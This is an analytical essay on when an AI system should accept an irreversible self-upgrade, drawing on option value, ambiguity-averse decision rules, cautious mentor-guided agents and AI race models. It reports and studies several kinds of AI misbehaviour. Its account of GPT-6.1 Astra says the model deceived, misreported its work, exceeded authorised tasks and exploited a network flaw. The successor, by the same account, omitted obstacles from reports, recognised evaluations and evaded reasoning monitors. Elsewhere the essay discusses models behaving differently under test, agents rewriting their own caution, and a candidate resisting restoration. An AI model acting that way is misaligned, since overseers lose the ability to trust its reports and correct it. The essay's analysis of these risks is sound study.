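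*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for this ability inside six models by training linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell evaluation prompts from those in ordinary use. In every model, the best probe scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The paper also cites 2025 work suggesting that evaluation awareness increases with model size. If so, a more capable candidate would be harder to test than the model it might replace.

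A score of 0.7 is far from perfect, and a model may detect the difference between a test and ordinary use without changing its behaviour. So B can't learn from these results what share of ruinous candidates would behave better under test. But B can tolerate only a very small share, so it should not assume there are none. Li and colleagues' benchmark also measures how easily models can recognise a particular evaluation, which could help developers choose tests that candidates are less likely to distinguish from real use.

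## Whether to wait before making a change that cannot be undone

A system that is unsure about an upgrade can delay it. In the meantime, someone may find a flaw in the upgrade, or a similar one may fail elsewhere. Waiting is especially attractive when the upgrade is irreversible, because the system can still upgrade later but cannot undo an upgrade that ruins it. The extra value of keeping a choice open while learning more is called option value.

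Economists first worked out this problem for land development. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness that someone could develop now or later, when the value of preserving it was still uncertain. Because development could not be undone, only preserving the land kept both choices open. In a similar analysis published the same year, *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Claude Henry showed that people who replace uncertain benefits with their averages, and ignore what they might learn later, choose the irreversible act too often.

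Arrow and Fisher call the missing amount quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It does not depend on disliking risk, so even someone who cares only about the average result should count it.

### What waiting is worth to A and B

Suppose that waiting will reveal for certain whether the leap is safe. System A will then leap in the 80% of cases where it works and stay as it is in the other 20%:

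0.80 × 0.999 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.939

Leaping now is worth 0.799, while waiting would be worth 0.939 if delay did not reduce the eventual value. The difference of 0.14 is the value of a perfect test, since waiting gives A the same information but takes time rather than money. If delay reduces the eventual value by a fraction d, A should wait as long as (1 − d) × 0.939 is more than 0.799, so d must be below about 15%. For example, if there is a 1% chance each month that A's goal becomes unattainable, A should be willing to wait up to 16 months for the answer.

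If waiting gives System A only the result of the 90% accurate test, it should give up at most 11% of the eventual value to wait. System B gets 0.995 if it waits for a certain answer and 0.98 if it refuses the leap outright, so it should give up at most 1.5%.

These limits assume that the system achieves nothing while it waits, but often it can keep working. Suppose A has 100 equally valuable tasks to do in sequence, and a ruinous leap would lose all the remaining ones. A averages 79.9 successes if it leaps at the start, and 80.0 if it does the first 58 tasks as it is and then learns whether the leap is safe before deciding. So A should be willing to do more than half its work at the old standard to avoid leaping without knowing whether it is safe. B would refuse to leap without knowing anyway, so it loses nothing by waiting and should keep the option open however long the answer takes.

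The leap is an easy case because it is all or nothing. If A could choose how large a change to make, expecting to learn more might not always be a reason to choose a smaller one. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when the decider is very reluctant to trade results now for results later.

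### When an investment must be worth twice its cost

A related theory is about business investments. A firm that could build a factory has something like a financial option, the right but not the obligation to buy an asset at a fixed price. Economists call such opportunities real options. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel derived the standard rule for when to invest in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made it the centre of their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

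In the model, a firm can pay a cost I at any time to get a project worth V. It cannot recover the cost afterwards. V drifts up and down at random, and the firm always knows its current value. Three numbers describe the situation:

- r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the firm marks down future money.
- δ is the payout rate, the yearly income from the finished project as a fraction of V, which the firm misses while it waits.
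- σ is the volatility, which measures how much V fluctuates in a year.

The firm should invest once V reaches a threshold V*:

V* = [β / (β − 1)] × I

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ² )

To derive the threshold, suppose the firm plans to invest when V first reaches some level x. A dollar received at that moment is worth (V/x)^β dollars today, which is less than a dollar because the moment may be far off or never come. The plan is therefore worth (x − I) × (V/x)^β. A higher x means a bigger profit but a longer wait, and the plan is worth the most when x = V*.

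In the textbook case, r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%. Then β is 2 and V* is twice I, so the firm should wait to build until the project is worth twice its cost. Suppose the project costs $1 million and is currently worth $1.5 million. Building now would earn a profit of $500,000, but the right to build later is worth $562,500, so the firm should wait.

Higher volatility favors waiting. To justify investing now, the project must be worth 1.4 times its cost if volatility is 10%, and 3.7 times if it is 40%. A higher payout rate lowers this threshold because waiting then costs more. Raising the rate to 8%, with the other numbers as in the textbook case, lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.4 times the cost.

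In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) asks how this kind of option value relates to the one in Arrow and Fisher's work. Suppose System A loses 5% of the eventual value by delaying. Waiting for a certain answer is then worth 0.892, waiting and leaping without an answer is worth 0.759, and leaping now is worth 0.799. Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value counts only the information, so it is 0.892 − 0.759 = 0.133. Dixit and Pindyck's option value also subtracts what A loses by postponing the leap, so it is 0.892 − 0.799 = 0.093. A should use Dixit and Pindyck's value to decide whether to wait.

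### Why the rule does not carry over to self-upgrades

The textbook rule's factor of 2 makes sense only when the value of the project can keep growing, and A's chance of success can never exceed 100%. No upgrade can be worth twice the 70% that A already has, so under this rule A would turn down even a leap that was certain to work. A ratio below 2 is therefore not a reason for A to wait in this case, where the leap is worth 0.799, or 1.14 times the 0.70 that A gives up.

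The uncertainty also has a different source. The firm watches V change a little every day. A doesn't know whether the leap would ruin it, but the answer is already fixed. News about the risk will probably come all at once, as when someone finds a bug, and may never come if nobody is looking. So however uncertain the stakes are, A has a reason to wait only if it expects somebody to learn more about them.

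A firm that makes a bad investment loses its money but can usually invest in something else later, whereas a ruined system loses every later choice, including any better upgrade that might have come along. The model also assumes that the opportunity lasts forever, but a rival may take it.

### Learning by making the change

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. Hanemann (1985) calls this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. The assumption is doubtful for many upgrades, since developers may not find out how a candidate handles month-long projects until it has worked on some.

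If a system can learn whether the leap is safe only by leaping, and can't undo it, waiting is pointless. A should leap now and B should refuse permanently. The answer changes if the upgrade can be tried on a small scale first. Suppose a developer runs many copies of B, each with its own goal, and upgrades one of them. That copy's expected utility falls by 0.181. But if the upgrade works, which has an 80% chance, the developer can upgrade all the others and gain 0.019 for each. The experiment is worth doing if there are at least 12 other copies, provided that any damage stays within the first copy and the developer can see it before upgrading the rest.

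A backup has a similar effect. If B could always return to its old version after a failed leap, it would have nothing to lose by trying. If the backup sometimes fails, B should try the leap only if the chance of a successful restoration is above 92%. That may be realistic for a program that crashes, but less so for a candidate that ends up with a different goal, since the candidate would have a reason to prevent the restoration.

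Delay can be irreversible too. The OECD points out that both the benefits and the costs of a policy can be impossible to recover. For instance, money spent on a fishing fleet can't easily go to anything else. An AI system that searches for medical treatments cannot help patients who die while it waits for a safer upgrade. When both choices can do permanent damage, irreversibility alone doesn't show that waiting is better, and whoever decides has to compare the losses from each.

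### Economic models of delaying AI

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply the case for waiting to society as a whole in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that makes it more productive but might allow a disaster through misuse. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is possible, and people become more confident that it isn't the longer they go without one.

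Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should gradually adopt a technology that could cause a disaster, usually slowly at first and then faster. If the damage from a disaster is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technological progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Private firms adopt it too quickly when they do not bear all the damage.

Joshua Gans objects to how people learn in such models. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he argues that regulators may discover harms only when people use AI in the real world. They then learn little by waiting, and faster adoption is generally better because problems surface sooner. The argument is stronger if society can reverse adoption.

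Which model fits depends on the harm. Gans's argument works well for harms like biased hiring software, where early users reveal a problem that regulators can then fix. It does not work for ruin, because no one could use the lesson afterward. But Acemoglu and Lensman's argument does not show that A should wait. A year without disaster is reassuring only if the technology could have caused one during that time. Nobody is running A's candidate, so such a year would not be evidence that the candidate is safe.

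In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers a much larger leap. He asks when superintelligence would be best for people alive now, and compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 more years to live without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, if it keeps everyone as healthy as a young adult. By the same break-even formula, 1 − 40/1400, developing it raises their life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence only doubled the 40 years, the limit would be 50%.

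Even with such a high limit, waiting may be better, because the risk may fall as safety research progresses. Suppose that 1% of people die each year and that almost all the value lies in the long lives after superintelligence. Waiting another year is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by more than about 1% of its current level. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% in a year would be enough, but cutting it to 19.5% would not. Bostrom's fuller models also include discounting and the quality of life. In many of them, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Researchers can learn more during the pause because they have the actual system to study. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

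Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation, which is the obvious objection to it. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted all the people who might ever live and concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The two papers give such different answers mainly because they count different people. A self-upgrading system would face the same issue, because a month's delay matters far more if its goal covers only the next year than if it covers the next million years.

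### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything regarding safety and alignment involves a trade-off.

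According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), the new model wrote better and needed less human help with multi-step tasks. OpenAI passed up these benefits to keep a less capable model that it trusted more. It still planned to investigate the causes of the new model's problems, train the model's base further and use that base for later GPT-6 models.

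OpenAI also suspended training of its most powerful models that month, but for a different reason. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) explains that another model had exploited a flaw in its network settings to get answers from an outside chatbot. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI later resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access.

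OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, only two and a half to seven weeks after the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. But it is unclear how much safer the new model is. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares it with GPT-6 Astra, the model before the shelved one. The two performed similarly on most alignment evaluations, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which is close to one of the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It also showed more signs of recognising evaluations, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

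These results show that a delay can end with important doubts unresolved. In the calculation for System A, waiting always brings a certain answer, but a company that waits two months may get only a somewhat different candidate and another set of ambiguous test results. This does not mean OpenAI was wrong to wait, since GPT-6.1 Astra might have done worse on the same tests.

Releasing a model is also easier to undo than System A's leap, because OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. But some effects would outlast the withdrawal. The system card describes how a model that helps with AI research could alter evaluation results or produce unsuitable training data. If nobody noticed these errors, they could weaken the safety measures for later models, and restoring the old model would not remove the errors.

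## How to decide when the odds of failure are unknown

The calculations so far have used a 20% chance that the leap ruins the system. A developer that had tried a thousand similar upgrades could estimate that figure from the results. A new kind of upgrade has no such results, and after studying the same candidate, one engineer might put the chance of ruin at 5% and another at 40%. Economists call this "ambiguity", meaning uncertainty in which the decision-maker has no single probability it trusts, and reserve "risk" for cases with known probabilities.

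In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that shows the difference between known and unknown odds. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people offered $100 for drawing a red ball prefer the urn with the known mixture, and they still prefer it when the prize is for a black ball. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain both choices, because red and black would each have to be less than 50% likely.

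An expected utility maximiser would still average the possible risks into a single figure. If System A gave equal weight to every risk between 5% and 40%, the average would be 22.5%. Leaping would then be worth 0.774, against 0.70 for staying, so A would leap. But A has no evidence for weighting the risks equally, and several decision rules don't rely on a single average.

### Four rules for choosing under ambiguity

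For A, leaping has an expected utility of 0.949 if the risk of ruin is 5% and 0.599 if it is 40%. Staying is worth 0.70 either way.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out maximin expected utility in 1989. The decider works out the lowest expected utility each option could have, given the range of probabilities, and picks the option whose lowest figure is highest. A compares 0.599 with 0.70 and refuses the leap. (Abraham Wald's older maximin rule compares worst outcomes instead. It is no help here, because A might fail whether or not it leaps, so both options score 0.)

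Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much less an option is worth than the best one available. If A leaps and the risk is 40%, its regret is 0.70 − 0.599, or about 0.10. If it stays and the risk is 5%, its regret is 0.949 − 0.70, or about 0.25. Leaping has the smaller maximum regret, so A leaps under this rule.

Leonid Hurwicz proposed judging each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. If A applies this rule to expected utilities, it leaps when it puts more than 29% of the weight on the best case.

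Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji's smooth model does assign weights to the possible probabilities, but then penalises spread:

value of an option = sum over q of [ weight of q × φ(expected utility at q) ]

Here q is the risk of ruin and φ (phi) is a function that flattens as expected utility rises, so a value of q that lowers expected utility counts for more than one that raises it by the same amount. One such function is φ(x) = −e^(−kx), where a higher k means more aversion to ambiguity. The table weights risks of 5% and 40% equally and shows the smooth model's scores converted back into expected utility.

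| Rule | Leaping | Staying | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected utility | 0.599 | 0.70 | Stay |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.25 | Leap |
| Hurwicz, half the weight on each case | 0.774 | 0.70 | Leap |
| Smooth model, k = 2 | 0.744 | 0.70 | Leap |
| Smooth model, k = 10 | 0.666 | 0.70 | Stay |

System B should refuse under all of them. Even at a 5% risk of ruin, upgrading is worth only 0.949 to B, compared with 0.98 for refusing. B's regret from refusing is zero, but from upgrading it could reach 0.38.

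### How the range decides the answer

Under maximin, only the highest ruin risk the system considers possible matters. A leaps if that risk is below 29.9%, its break-even point, and B leaps if it is below 1.9%. Ranges of 5–40% and 39–40% therefore give the same answer, although the first is much more encouraging.

With only two options, as here, minimax regret depends on the midpoint of the range of possible failure probabilities. A leaps if that midpoint is below 29.9%. If the bottom of the range is 5%, A leaps as long as the top is below about 55%.

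Whoever sets the range therefore largely makes the decision. Under maximin, an engineer can reverse A's choice by adding one disaster to the list, however unlikely it is. If the range extends to 100%, the leap's worst case is 0, and any system that might succeed without the leap must refuse it. It must also refuse every other change that nobody can prove safe.

Testing does not help such a system, because Bayes' rule can never lower a probability of 100%. If the range stopped at 99% instead, three passes on the 90% accurate test would bring the top down to 12%, and A would leap.

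When the probability of failure is in the original range of 5–40%, testing can make the choice of rule irrelevant. One pass lowers the range to 0.6–6.9%, and A should leap under both maximin and minimax regret. One fail raises it to 32–86%, and A should refuse under both. B needs two passes, which lower the range to 0.06–0.8%, entirely below its limit. These results assume that the test's accuracy is known, which is doubtful if candidates can recognise the test.

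Maximin favours the incumbent only when the incumbent's prospects are clearer than the candidate's. Suppose A's chance of success without the leap were anywhere from 50% to 80%, perhaps because its environment was changing. The worst case would then be 50% for staying and 59.9% for leaping, so under maximin A would now leap.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that learns its own range of plausible world-models and plans for the worst case within it. Each world-model is a hypothesis about how the world responds to the agent's actions, and the agent updates the models' probabilities as it learns. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a threshold β (beta). It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward across those models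 and follows the plan for which that figure is highest. With β at 95%, it ignores the least probable models, which together hold roughly 5% of the probability.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor, which could be a person or a program known to be safe. The agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate what the mentor would achieve. If that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every plan has a worst case of zero.

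Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. Their main safety result is that if an event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if nobody can define or recognise it.

The proof uses a nightmare model for each event. This model matches the real world until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no observation can count against the nightmare model relative to the truth. If β is high enough to include the model, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor. The chance that this protection ever fails is at most

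(1 − β) / (initial probability of the nightmare model)

If the nightmare model starts with a probability of one in a million, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires a β of 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the probability of both the true world-model and the nightmare model.

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent that had never rewritten itself would leave the first rewrite to its mentor, including a rewrite that would have worked. (This extends their model, in which nothing the agent does can change its decision rule.)

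The agent can sometimes outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, and the agent learns to favour the better action at any level of pessimism. For complex environments, Cohen and Hutter offer only an informal argument that the agent would modestly outperform a human. The agent also takes too much computation to run in general, and its performance guarantees hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes finding a practical approximation of a related pessimistic imitator as an open problem, and adds that keeping an AI close to human behaviour could limit superhuman ability.

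### Newer cautious agents

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) begins with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. No agent can guarantee a good result without further assumptions. The paper assumes that the agent can ask a mentor for help and that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

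One proposed agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Over time, its average shortfall against the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both fall to zero. Unlike most earlier guarantees of this type, the result allows for irreversible errors and an unlimited number of situations. But learning may be extremely slow. If it takes ten numbers to describe a situation, halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps.

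A mentor can help an AI system decide whether to upgrade itself only if the mentor knows more about the upgrade than the system does. If the upgrade is really new, the mentor may not know more, and there may be no similar case to learn from.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a small working agent based on infra-Bayesianism. This theory extends Bayesian reasoning to possibilities the agent assigns no probabilities to, by having it choose according to the worst case among them. In the most relevant experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a safe world these are the only risks, but in a risky world the better option occasionally loses 1,000.

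When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent, which chooses based on the worst case, suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs. An ordinary Bayesian agent that initially believed only 1% were risky suffered one in 65% of runs. But a Bayesian agent with the correct initial belief also had a rate of 4%, so choosing based on the worst case helped only when compared with starting from a badly wrong belief.

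The infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to large losses when danger was rare. With only 1% of worlds risky, the agent had no catastrophes, but its median loss against the best policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the correctly informed Bayesian. The Bayesian had a catastrophe in 1.5% of runs, which adds roughly 15 to its average loss, so caution still caused more loss than it prevented. Aryal and colleagues present the agent as a proof of concept, and so far it handles only very simple problems.

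### When a cautious agent refuses free information

Good's theorem, that free evidence never lowers expected utility, does not extend to agents with imprecise probabilities. Suppose A knows that exactly 20% of candidates like this one are ruinous, so it plans to upgrade. Each candidate also has an indicator, which is green on half of them and red on the other half, and nobody knows what the colors mean. Every ruinous candidate might show green, in which case a green one has a 40% risk and a red one has none, or every ruinous candidate might show red, which would reverse those risks.

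If A looks, its range becomes 0–40% whichever colour it sees. Under maximin it then refuses the leap, and its expected utility is 0.70. If it doesn't look, it leaps, and its expected utility is 0.799. A would therefore give up some expected utility to avoid seeing the reading, even though looking uses no resources. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency, because A's best plan beforehand is to leap whatever the colour, but it abandons that plan once it sees any colour.

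Minimax regret avoids the problem in this case because the midpoint is still 20%. However, adding an option that A doesn't choose can change its choice between the others. If the range is again 5–40%, A might also be offered another upgrade, worth 0.95 if the leap's risk is 40% and 0.50 if it is 5%. The largest regrets are then 0.35 for leaping, 0.25 for staying and 0.45 for the new upgrade, so A switches from leaping to staying.

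One way defenders of maximin answer the charge of inconsistency is to put a condition on the range of probabilities. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) credits Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider with such a condition, called rectangularity, which guarantees consistent plans. In A's case, the range must then include the possibility that the risk is 40% after green and also 40% after red, so the overall risk could be 40% too. A therefore refuses from the start. Its plans are consistent, but only because it ignores its knowledge that the overall risk is 20%. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) likewise finds that imposing the condition can increase the ambiguity an agent perceives.

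Resolute choice is a more attractive reply. The agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, as *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) discusses. People find sticking to a plan hard, but an AI could write the plan into its own code.

Infra-Bayesian updating has a similar effect. After seeing green, the agent still counts what its plan would have earned after red. If all the ruinous candidates are green, all the red ones are safe, and this offsets the danger. Leaping keeps its value of 0.799, and A follows its plan. The drawback is that A's choice depends partly on a red reading that it knows did not occur.

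### Would a cautious agent keep its rule?

An agent that can rewrite its code may also be able to rewrite its decision rule. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, calls a decision rule self-recommending if someone who used it to choose between rules would keep it. He argues that a rule that is not self-recommending cannot be the correct account of rational choice, since it can never be irrational to follow the correct account.

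In his main test, the agent expects to choose between two options whose utilities depend on which of two states of the world is real. It treats all utilities between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Expected utility passes the test. Maximin expected utility fails for every range he plots that starts at zero, and for others such as 10–30%. The agent would do better, by its own standard, to treat the midpoint of its range as a known probability. The midpoint for A's leap is 22.5%, so A would leap.

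Wald's maximin and Hurwicz's rule pass, but Pettigrew is not very impressed. The worst possible result is 0 under any rule, so maximin gives no reason to reject itself. He does not test minimax regret or the smooth model.

Another of his examples helps explain why maximin can do badly over several decisions. Someone chooses between 1 unit of utility for certain and a gamble that pays 3 if it rains tomorrow and 0 otherwise. They then choose between 1 for certain and a gamble that pays 3 if it *doesn't* rain and 0 if it does. Under maximin they take the certain unit both times and end up with 2, though taking both gambles would have guaranteed 3. They guarded against the worst case in each choice, even though the two worst cases could not both happen.

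Even when the probabilities are known, caution about single acts can conflict with caution about whole policies. Suppose a system can make 100 independent minor changes, each equally likely to save two hours of work or waste one. A cautious system that judged each change separately might refuse them all. Accepting them all would save 50 hours on average, with less than a one in 2,000 chance of wasting time overall. If the same system were choosing a policy for its successor, it might choose to accept them all.

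Considering many changes together does not help agents with constant absolute risk aversion, which would refuse the whole set as well as each change alone. Accepting many changes also does not spread the risk if they all depend on the same unknown, or if one failure could end the series.

A developer's worry is that an AI might remove the caution it was given. Everitt and colleagues' theorem shows that a realistic agent would protect its utility function, but it assumes the agent maximises expected utility, so it does not show that an agent would protect a different decision rule.

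The caution might weaken without disappearing. Pettigrew also tests Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. In one version, an exponent sets the level of caution, with 1 meaning no extra caution and higher numbers meaning more. An agent with an exponent of 2 would prefer one between about 1.2 and 2 to its own, and an agent with 1.5 would prefer one between 1.05 and 1.5. An AI could therefore move from 2 to 1.5 and later to 1.1, which it would originally have considered too bold. The original AI would therefore have a reason to lock the rule after the first change.

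Buchak rejects the broader claim that only expected utility maximisers are rational. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, she replies to earlier arguments for that claim by Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs. Pettigrew himself thinks that finding one sequence of choices in which a rule does badly proves little, since the rule might make up for it in other sequences. A University of Oxford lecture handout gives the example of a very risk-averse agent following Buchak's theory, which can be exploited in one sequence of gambles but still prefers to decline them all because it might face a different sequence.

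Whether a rule recommends itself also depends on which decisions the agent expects to face. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, in *Choosing How to Choose*, claim only that theories accommodating risk undermine themselves under some kinds of uncertainty about future decisions. If A expects to face only a single leap, choosing a rule is the same as choosing whether to leap, so A has no reason to abandon maximin. The reason to abandon it comes from the other decisions the rule would govern. A developer could weaken that reason by using maximin only for irreversible changes and expected utility for everything else.

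## How rivals change the risk worth taking

In the cases so far, a system that refused an upgrade stayed exactly as good as it was, but a rival can make that system less valuable. If a competitor buys a better trading program, a company will earn less with its old one, even though the old one works as well as ever.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival will upgrade successfully, which would cut System B's chance of success from 98% to 60%. Staying as it is then has an expected utility of

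0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.79

B's break-even ruin risk rises from 1.9% to 20.9% (1 − 0.79/0.999). The leap is as dangerous as before and still worth 0.799, but that is now slightly more than staying is worth, so B should leap even without a test.

This result is fragile because it assumes that a successful leap fully protects B from the rival. If the rival's upgrade would hurt B in the same proportion whether or not B had upgraded, u0 and u1 shrink by the same factor and B's limit is still 1.9%. The untested leap is worth taking only if an upgraded B keeps at least a 97.6% chance of success after the rival upgrades. Even with full protection, B should refuse if the chance of a rival upgrade is below 48%.

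The rival also gives B a reason to test. Without a rival, one 90% accurate test was worth nothing to B, but now B should leap after a pass and stay after a fail:

0.72 × 0.999 + 0.26 × 0.79 = 0.925

That is much better than the 0.799 from leaping without testing. B should skip the test only if the delay would lose it more than the difference, which is about 13.6% of the eventual value.

The most obvious risk of delay is that the rival might finish first. Even if the leap can no longer help B once the rival has upgraded, testing is still better unless at least 91% of the danger from the rival falls within the testing period. So skipping the test is justified only if the rival is about to finish, not merely working on an upgrade.

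### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model

B's rival had a fixed chance of upgrading, but real rivals react to one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each choosing how much safety to give up for speed.

Each of n teams has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

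A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Take the case where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The two effects balance when

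s = μ / (e × n)

If μ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), so it rises with enmity (e) and the number of teams (n). It falls as μ rises, because a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

How much risk a team takes depends on what it knows about its rivals. If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams take the least care over safety. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins with a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ (delta) is its lead over the second team. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake.

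The table applies their formulas to a race with μ = 2 and gives the risk of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

More teams, more enmity and more information usually make this race more dangerous, but there are two exceptions. When skill matters little (low μ) and enmity is low, the race can be safer if teams know one another's capabilities than if each knows only its own. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42% if they know each other's capabilities and 56% if they don't. When skill matters a great deal, adding teams that know only their own capability can reduce the risk. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3.0% to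 1.3%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to want to skimp on safety.

The main limitation for a decision like B's is that every team has to race. No team can keep its old system or wait until safety research makes the new one less dangerous.

### When rivals can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the technology, deploy a weaker version that it knows how to use more safely, or wait until it understands the technology better.

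In this model, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. If the rivals are very hostile and the trailing state still has a reasonable chance of winning, it will gamble on a technology it barely understands. Once it catches up, it can compete without taking such a large risk. But if hostility is moderate, or the trailing state is too far behind to have much hope, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, by contrast, a smaller lead always means less safety when everyone knows everyone's capability.

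Making a technology safer can also backfire, because rivals may then use a version they would otherwise have avoided. For example, suppose the leap has a 25% risk of ruin, above B's limit of 20.9%, so B stays as it is. Safety researchers then reduce the risk to 20%, and B leaps. B gains slightly, but anyone else whom its ruin would harm now faces a 20% risk instead of none. Even if the researchers had cut the risk to 10%, those bystanders would be in more danger than before. They benefit from safety research only if B was going to leap anyway, or if the research removes nearly all the risk.

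*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about information. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they find they are close. Overall, public information is less dangerous than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. Armstrong and his co-authors may be more pessimistic because they model the most decisive kind of race, in which the highest score always wins.

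### Private ruin and shared ruin

The risk worth taking also depends on whom a failed upgrade harms. A candidate that crashes its owner's servers ruins only the owner, while one that escapes human control could ruin everyone. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety procedures work faster and save money, but only they bear the risk. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, every team scores 0 after a disaster, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out.

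Rivals can be less careful when ruin is shared than when it is private. Suppose B's rival is certain to take the same leap, with a 20% risk of ruin. If ruin is private, B keeps its 98% chance of success when the rival ruins itself, so staying is worth 0.676 and B's break-even ruin risk is 32%. If ruin is shared, the rival's failure destroys B too, so staying is worth only 0.48 and B's break-even ruin risk rises to 40%.

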